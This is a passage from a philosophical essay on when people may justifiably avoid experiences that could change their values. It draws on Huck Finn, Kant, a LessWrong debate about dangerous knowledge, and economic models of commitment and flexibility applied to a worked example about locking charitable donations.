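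Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who also had feelings that conflicted with his principles, but who acted on the principles. In a speech to SS leaders at Posen in October 1943, Himmler praised men who had stood among heaps of corpses and stayed, as he saw it, decent. He also complained that every German seemed to know one good Jew who ought to be spared. Knowing Jews personally led people to want exceptions to the policy, and Himmler treated this as weakness. Bennett recommends testing one's principles against sympathy, and keeping that sympathy sharp so that the test can work, though he doesn't claim that sympathy is always right. His essay ends with Wilfred Owen's poem *Insensibility*, which curses people who "by choice" made themselves immune to pity.

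Martin makes that choice when he refuses the job. So does a rich man who takes the long way to his office because a street of beggars would upset him. The detour may be sensible by his present values, since he wants to keep his money and expects that seeing the beggars would make him give some away.

Immanuel Kant thought that people have a duty not to take such detours. This is surprising, because he is famous for holding that actions have moral worth when done from duty, not from feeling. He even held that merely catching another person's pain can't be a duty, because it adds to the suffering in the world. But in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he writes that we should seek out places where poor people lack necessities, and not shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons to escape feelings we may be unable to resist. He thinks nature gave us these feelings to bring about what the thought of duty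 alone might not. Kant is therefore telling people to enter these surroundings *because* they will influence people without argument.

Contact with suffering doesn't always awaken compassion. Alypius saw a man fall in the amphitheatre and wanted more, and Seneca went home from a midday show crueller than he had left. Sympathy can also mislead, as when a parent can't bear to hold a child still for an injection. But a visitor to a sickroom can learn from the patient what the illness is like, whereas a spectator in the amphitheatre meets mostly other spectators. This suggests an extra reason to be suspicious of avoidance when it keeps someone away from the people his choices affect. That reason doesn't apply to Ana, because the charity would bring her closer to poor people than the firm would. It does apply to Martin, because he won't meet the people he wants to expel.

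### The dispute over dangerous thoughts

In 2010, a LessWrong member writing as WrongBot started a long argument by proposing that people should avoid learning some true information, because the conscious mind has little control over what the brain does with it. The main example was research on average differences in intelligence between the sexes and between other groups. WrongBot had watched several intelligent people reluctantly accept such a finding and then start treating individual members of the group worse, and so had decided not to look for such research.

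Many commenters thought this betrayed the forum's purpose. One wrote that if his values rested on not knowing certain facts, then he wanted his values to change. Another pointed out that it is hard to help a disadvantaged group while refusing to find out how it is disadvantaged. A third asked how an uninformed person can know what to stay uninformed about. Others doubted the evidence. They argued that people who already look down on a group are more likely to look for findings that support their view, so WrongBot might have had cause and effect backwards.

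Commenters also disagreed about how easily reading changes people. One found the fear of brainwashing silly and said that nobody becomes a Communist from reading *Das Kapital*. Another replied that he had once become a Trotskyist partly through reading Trotsky.

The most useful defence of WrongBot described how a true belief could lead to a larger number of false ones. Suppose that people with orange eyes average 99 on an intelligence test where everyone else averages 100. Someone who learns this may start to notice every mistake an orange-eyed person makes, and end up underestimating each of them by far more than one point. This breaks the first of Good's assumptions about the person, that she will update correctly, and need not involve her values. A possible remedy, short of ignorance, is to teach people about the distortion along with the finding. Where people can't correct for a distortion,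 they may do better to withhold a particular fact at the moment of decision. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, discusses an apparent conflict between using all one's evidence and the demands of anti-discrimination, with information about an applicant's sex as an example. Withholding that information is a narrower measure than WrongBot's proposal to avoid the subject, because an employer who keeps it off the form can still read everything published about the sexes.

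WrongBot's response to criticism should also worry anyone who adopts such a policy. When several commenters called the proposal dangerous, WrongBot took this as a sign that some ideas really are dangerous, and reported being more convinced than before. Martin could treat objections to his policy the same way, and then no objection would count against it.

### Safeguards, and whether a fanatic could pass them

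Gwillen, WrongBot and Martin would all say that their values are worth protecting. A safeguard that works only for people with good values is therefore no use, because everyone will count their own values as good. A useful safeguard has to concern how people avoid things, and one test of it is whether Martin could satisfy it and carry on as before.

The most natural safeguard is to hear the arguments without immersing oneself in the surroundings. Ana can read the best case against aid and discuss it with someone from the consultancy without joining the firm. This takes little effort, and it separates persuasion by the arguments from erosion by the surroundings about as well as anything can.

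Unfortunately, Martin could do it too. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* notes that someone can avoid the influence of evidence by looking at it with a firm intention to refute it. Martin could read many books that way and call himself well informed. It would be harder to fake if he had to summarise the other side well enough for its members to accept the summary, and write down beforehand what would change his mind.

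The safeguard has a second weakness, which affects honest people as well. In Huck's town the arguments favoured slavery, so if he had considered only arguments he would have turned Jim in. He couldn't have learned what he knew about Jim from a book. Someone who avoids immersion should therefore supplement reading with some other contact with the people concerned, such as a few long conversations.

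Another test is whether one would accept the same policy from an opponent. If gwillen thinks a loyal Google employee can fairly turn down a job at a company whose values he dislikes, as long as he still listens to its staff, then gwillen can claim the same permission. Someone on the LessWrong thread applied this test to WrongBot, whose argument reminded him of a conservative argument that people aren't wise enough to safely handle the freedom to live unconventionally. If WrongBot would reject that argument from a conservative, WrongBot needs further support to use it.

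This test catches people who make an exception for themselves. Martin fails it if he complains that immigrants keep to themselves, but passes if he would be glad for both sides to stay apart. The philosopher R. M. Hare found the same limit in his own theory of moral reasoning, which asks people to accept their principles from every position, including the victim's. He imagined a Nazi so devoted to his ideal that he would agree to die if he turned out to be Jewish, and admitted that he couldn't refute such a person by logic alone. Hare thought such fanatics were rare. The test is also less demanding than Hare's, because Martin only has to accept that his opponents may avoid him, not that they may expel him.

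A fanatic would find it harder to pass a check by someone outside both groups, because he doesn't control the answer. Ana could describe the two jobs to an old teacher who has never worked for a law firm or a charity. She could ask whether people who joined the firm seem to have changed for reasons they can explain, and whether she herself sounds afraid of being wrong. Those questions would be more useful than asking whose values are better. WrongBot had no such check on the impression that certain findings turn people into bigots.

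Martin can get round this by choosing the adviser himself. He may pick an uncle who agrees with the movement but doesn't belong to it, or reject everyone else as already corrupted. He would have much less freedom to do this if somebody who disagreed with him had to approve the choice, as two sides in a dispute agree on an arbitrator. Even then, the adviser has to come from far enough outside not to share the view in question. Nearly everyone Huck could have asked in Missouri would have told him to return Jim to Miss Watson, including people who had never owned a slave.

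The last safeguard is to limit the avoidance in time. A commenter defended WrongBot by recalling that he had once left referees' reports on an article unopened until he met a deadline, because he knew that reading them would distract him from the more urgent job. Others objected that he knew when he would open them, whereas WrongBot had named no date. One asked what people would think of a creationist who kept putting off reading a book against creationism until conditions were safe. The first commenter answered that the creationist could be reasonable only if he was honestly trying to work out what would make the book safe, and meant to read it then. WrongBot expected that the knowledge wouldn't be dangerous for ever.

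A time limit on avoidance makes most sense where the danger will pass. Political attitudes seem to be most changeable in late adolescence, so a nineteen-year-old might avoid a charismatic group until she is twenty-five and then go and hear what it has to offer. But parents in Martin's movement could use the same reasoning to keep their children away from immigrants until the children's opinions have set, and Plato treats his guardians in much the same way. Martin could also promise to reconsider the hospital in two years, find then that it still looked dangerous, and renew the promise. To prevent this, the avoidance would have to end on schedule unless someone other than Martin agreed to extend it.

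## How firmly to bind when the change might be for the better

Huck Finn would have been wrong to leave the raft to protect his principles. Ana's sums exclude the possibility of that kind of mistake because they count every change in her values as a loss. If the firm might change her for the better, a lock on her giving could constrain a future Ana who judges better than she does now. She can't tell in advance whether she will change for better or worse, but she can work out how likely an improvement would have to be before the lock did more harm than good.

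### Why a longer menu can be better or worse

Economists have studied a similar problem by asking how people rank menus, where a person picks a menu now and one item from it later. Write A ≽ B when she thinks menu A is at least as good as menu B, and A ∪ B for the menu that has everything on either. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, examined people for whom

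if A contains B, then A ≽ B

A menu is at least as good as any shorter menu taken from it. Suppose a guest is booking dinner a week ahead and doesn't know whether she will want fish or meat. Each is equally likely, and the dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. Booking either dish now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, but keeping both open is worth 10. If she knew which she would want, the second dish would add nothing, so the extra 3 comes entirely from her uncertainty about her tastes.

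Temptation has the opposite effect. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but will crave a hamburger at noon. Their main condition, which they call Set Betweenness, is

if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

In words, combining two menus never gives a menu better than the better one or worse than the worse one. Together with some standard conditions, this means that she values a menu at

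U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u is how much she values a meal when it is the only one on offer, and v is how tempting it is. Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 3. The vegetarian dish alone is worth 10, and the hamburger alone is worth 4 + 3 − 3 = 4. A menu with both is worth 10 − 3 = 7, because she still orders the vegetarian dish but resisting the hamburger takes away 3. If the hamburger's v were 8, she would give in, and the menu with both would be worth 4 + 8 − 8 = 4, the same as the hamburger alone. Either way, she is better off choosing a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers.

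Hardly anyone can satisfy both conditions. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, Kreps's condition implies that the combined menu is at least as good as A, while Set Betweenness implies that it is no better than A. Both hold only for someone who judges every menu by its best item and therefore needs neither flexibility nor commitment.

Set Betweenness may be too strict even for temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that temptations might add up, making a combined menu worse than either part, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, dispute that the condition is the mark of a tempted person. Their earlier paper, *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), extended Kreps's approach to people who want commitment in some circumstances and flexibility in others. Such people act as if they had beliefs about which preferences they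 might later have. That is much closer to Ana's position, since she hopes to learn something at the firm and also fears what it will do to her.

### A floor under saving

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, combined the two motives in a model of saving. A person has a fixed sum to divide between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. Her need for money now is θ, which she will learn only when the time comes. Beforehand, she wants her later self to maximise

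θU(c) + W(k)

where U and W are the satisfaction she gets from spending and from savings. When the time comes, she will instead maximise

θU(c) + βW(k)

with β between 0 and 1. The lower β is, the more strongly present spending tempts her. If other people could check her need, she could sign a contract that allowed more spending exactly when she needed it. Since only she can observe it, she has to decide in advance which choices to leave open.

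Amador and colleagues prove that she should always set some minimum level of saving, as long as her need has an upper limit. (If it has none, she may do best to set no minimum at all.) They also prove when a minimum is the only restriction she should use. Let F(θ) be the probability that her need is no greater than θ, and f(θ) its density. The condition is that

G(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises, up to the need at which the minimum begins to bind. In effect, greater needs must not become rarer too quickly. If they did, she could gain by also removing some middling choices. Most people in that range would have modest needs and would move to saving more, and only a few would move to saving less.

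An example shows how much freedom the rule leaves. Suppose that she has 100 to divide, that U and W are both logarithms, and that her need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. These assumptions satisfy the condition, and the best minimum is then:

| β | Minimum saving | Chance that she still chooses freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 44 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 46 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0% |

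At β = 0.8, a person with need θ spends the amount she would have chosen in advance for a need of θ/0.8. When her need is 0.6, she spends 43 instead of the 37.5 she had wanted. But 43 would be the right amount for a need of 0.75, so a rule against spending 43 would also stop her when she had good reason to spend it. This is why the minimum-saving rule leaves her some discretion. Once her need passes 1.2, she spends as if it were above 1.5. Her need never gets that high, so she loses nothing by ruling out that much spending. The best minimum is slightly stricter than this. It starts to bind at a need of 1.0 and requires her to save 44, the right amount for the average need among the cases it covers.

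She can impose such a rule on herself by putting 44 into an account she can't open until later. Ana's lock on half of her giving sets the same kind of minimum, because she can still give more than 15 a year.

The saver's problem is still simpler than Ana's, because the saver's two selves disagree about how much the future matters but agree about how much she needs the money. When Amador and colleagues extend the model to many periods, they also assume that need in one period is unrelated to need in the next. Halac and Yared drop that assumption in a model of government budgets where shocks persist, which is closer to a lasting change of values.

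### When locking half of the giving pays

Suppose Ana works on a prisoner's appeal at the firm and comes to care about wrongly convicted people, whom she had hardly thought about before. Suppose too that this change is an improvement, and that the 105 she has locked away for the poor would do 255 of good if she spent it on appeals. The lock would then waste 150. If her values erode instead, the lock saves the 105 she would otherwise have spent on herself.

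Let q be the probability that a change is an improvement, supposing that her values change at all. Binding pays while

105 × (1 − q) > 150 × q

which holds while q is below 105/255, or about 0.41. The 60% chance that her values change doesn't appear in the formula. If they don't change, she gives the 15 a year anyway and the lock costs her nothing. That is a little too generous to the lock, since she might lose her job and need the money. *When Commitment Fails* points out that people who are overconfident about their income, or about the arrival of shocks, may commit themselves when they would do better not to.

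Ana might estimate q from the firm's former employees. If fifteen of them had lost their original aims, and an outsider judged that three of those had found something better for reasons they could explain, q would be about 20%. The lock would then be worth 105 × 0.8 − 150 × 0.2 = 54 to her if her values change. She should probably lower the estimate somewhat, because people are good at finding reasons for what they have come to want. The lock would be a mistake only if the true value of q were more than about twice 20%.

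### Ways out of the lock

An exit might reduce the waste, but it also lets out the later self whom Ana wants to hold. Let s be the share of the 105 that a lock with an exit still saves, and w the share of the 150 that it still wastes. Binding then pays while

105s × (1 − q) > 150w × q

If the exit reduces s and w equally, the threshold stays at 0.41.

A delay can easily do that. Suppose Ana can cancel the lock by giving two years' notice, and does so as soon as her values change, for better or worse. The lock then covers two of the remaining seven years. It saves 30 if her values erode and wastes 43 if they improve, so the threshold hasn't moved. A delay is good at stopping impulses that pass within the two years, but it doesn't distinguish a lasting change for the worse from a lasting change for the better.

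The threshold moves only if the two later Anas use the exit differently. If an Ana who has found a new cause always gives notice, but an Ana who has lost interest does so only half the time, the lock saves 67.5 on average in the case of erosion and the threshold rises to about 61%. But an Ana who has lost interest and wants a bigger flat has a strong motive to give notice. If she always does, and the Ana with the new cause does so only half the time, the threshold falls to about 24%.

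During the pandemic, Australia let people withdraw A$20,000 from their compulsory retirement accounts without a long delay or much screening. *A $100,000 marshmallow experiment* (Hamilton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that one in six did so. Within eight weeks, they had spent 43 to 48 cents of each dollar withdrawn, and gambling was the largest category. Poor financial health also predicted withdrawal, so the policy may have released money to people with urgent needs as well as to those who gambled it.

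Ana could instead let herself withdraw the money early for a penalty. *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2023) studies savers who differ in their needs and underestimate their own impatience. If all of them are equally impatient, the best arrangement is close to a single account with an early-withdrawal penalty of 1 − β, or 20% when β is 0.8. The penalty makes a tempted saver hesitate but still lets someone with a large need withdraw the money. It wouldn't deter Ana, though. She would pay 21 to keep 84 whether her values had eroded or she wanted the money for appeals. If the penalties went to the poor, the lock would save 21 in the first case and waste 30 in the second, so the threshold would again be 0.41.

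A chosen adviser can do better, if he can tell the two changes apart. Suppose he releases an improved Ana 80% of the time and an eroded one 20% of the time. On average, the lock then saves 84 if the change is for the worse and loses 30 if it is for the better, so binding is worthwhile while q is below 84/114, or about 74%. An adviser who decided by tossing a coin would leave the threshold where it was. At q = 0.2, the good adviser raises the value of the lock from 54 to about 61, so consulting him is worthwhile only if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 7. He matters far more at q = 0.5, where he raises the lock's value from −22.5 to 27.

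*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* reaches a comparable result for organisations that delegate decisions to someone who is well informed but biased. If audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. The agent acts freely up to the limit, and when the limit constrains him enough, he can ask for an audit and take whatever action it supports. The model assumes that the audit reveals the truth. Ana's adviser has no such test, and by the time Ana's values have eroded, she may well be a lawyer with three years' practice at making a case.

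She could also choose a lock that restricts mainly her eroded later self. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World*, finds that a person who spends on several things may want to cap particular kinds of spending, either alongside a minimum level of saving or instead of one. Ana is afraid of spending the money on herself, so she could rule that out and leave the choice of cause open, for example by paying into a fund that gives to any charity. An eroded Ana might send half of it to the opera, so suppose the fund saves only 50. An improved Ana could pay for most of the appeals from it, so suppose it wastes only 20. The threshold is then 50/70, or about 71%. The strict lock saves more, so it is still better when an improvement is unlikely, but the fund is better once q passes about 30%.

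### What each measure costs if the forecast was wrong

Full avoidance, which for Ana means working at the charity, does 200 units of good. At the firm without a lock, she would do 90 units if her values eroded, 300 if they stayed the same, and 600 if they improved. The last total is higher because the 210 she gave after year three would do 510 units of good. The table compares each measure with joining the firm without a lock.

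| Measure | Gain if her values erode | Cost if they don't change | Cost if they improve | Pays while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock half, no exit | 105 | 0 | 150 | 41% |
| Lock half, two years' notice | 30 | 0 | 43 | 41% |
| Lock half, adviser right 80% of the time | 84 | 0 | 30 | 74% |
| Fund open to any charity | 50 | 0 | 20 | 71% |
| Take the charity job | 110 | 100 | 400 | 8% |

Avoidance protects Ana slightly better than the strict lock does, but she loses far more if her forecast is wrong, because she gives up 100 even if her values would have survived. She originally preferred the charity, by 200 to 174, on the assumption that no change could be for the better. An 8% chance of improvement is enough to reverse that preference. The 8% figure relies on a generous estimate of the improvement. If a better cause made her money go only 1.5 times as far, the threshold would be about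 14%, which is still low enough that anyone who chooses avoidance should have a fairly firm reason to expect their values to erode.

The table leaves out two considerations. The first is that someone who joins with a lock learns whether her forecast was right and can tell the next recruit, which she can't do if she stays away. The second is that avoidance is often the easiest measure to reverse. If Ana's values stay as they are at the charity, she can apply to the firm next year, but she can't get back money she has already given away. Where offers like the firm's are common, turning one down sets her back a year or two rather than ten.

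Ana may also misjudge how strongly the firm will pull on her. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, studied a related mistake. Their planner has to finish a task in several steps, and the next step's cost always feels b times as large as it is. If she overestimates b, her total cost is at most her estimate of b times the lowest possible. If she underestimates b, the cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. That favours pessimism about one's future conduct, but the advantage can reverse when the aim is to collect rewards. A planner who predicts her bias correctly may then collect a tiny fraction of what was available, while one who expects no bias always gets at least 1/b of it. Removing a small, well-chosen fraction of the options greatly improves the worst case for the planner who foresees her bias. These results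 don't concern changes of values, but they suggest that a narrow restriction in the right place can achieve much of what a broad one would.

### Whose standard measures the improvement

All of these models judge the outcome from a fixed standpoint. Amador and colleagues' saver uses the ranking she had before she was tempted. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences in the morning and at lunchtime, so removing the hamburger makes her unambiguously better off. They contrast this with Strotz's model, where the selves disagree and removing an option is a clear gain only if every self benefits. Ana's case is like Strotz's. Her eroded self would say that the lock wasted 105, and might well call the change in her an improvement.

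Strohmaier and Messerli ask which preferences someone should consult when a course of study may change the career she prefers, and q depends on the answer. Ana could treat the matter as moral uncertainty, giving some probability to the view that wrongly convicted prisoners deserve more of her money than the poor do, and using that view to measure the waste. But if she can already name the view and thinks it better justified, then on Parfit's argument she has in effect changed her mind and should start paying for appeals now. So the q in her formula must mostly represent improvements she can't yet describe, and she has little evidence for setting it besides other people's histories and her own past changes of mind.

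The 150 is just as doubtful, because it depends on measuring help for prisoners and help for the poor on one scale. If the 255 should be 510, the lock wastes 405 and the threshold falls from 41% to 21%. If it should be 127.5, the lock wastes only 22.5 and the threshold rises to 82%. Ana has no neutral way to choose between these figures, just as she had no neutral way to compare her present self's utilities with her later self's.

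The fund's threshold is less sensitive to the choice. The same doubling and halving move it only between 56% and 83%, because the fund leaves the later Ana free to act on most of what she has learned. This gives Ana a reason to prefer the fund even if she doesn't know what an improvement would look like. But the reason holds only if the improvement isn't a realisation that she had been giving too much. If her brother fell ill and she came to think that she had neglected him for strangers, the fund would prevent her from using money that she ought to spend on his care.
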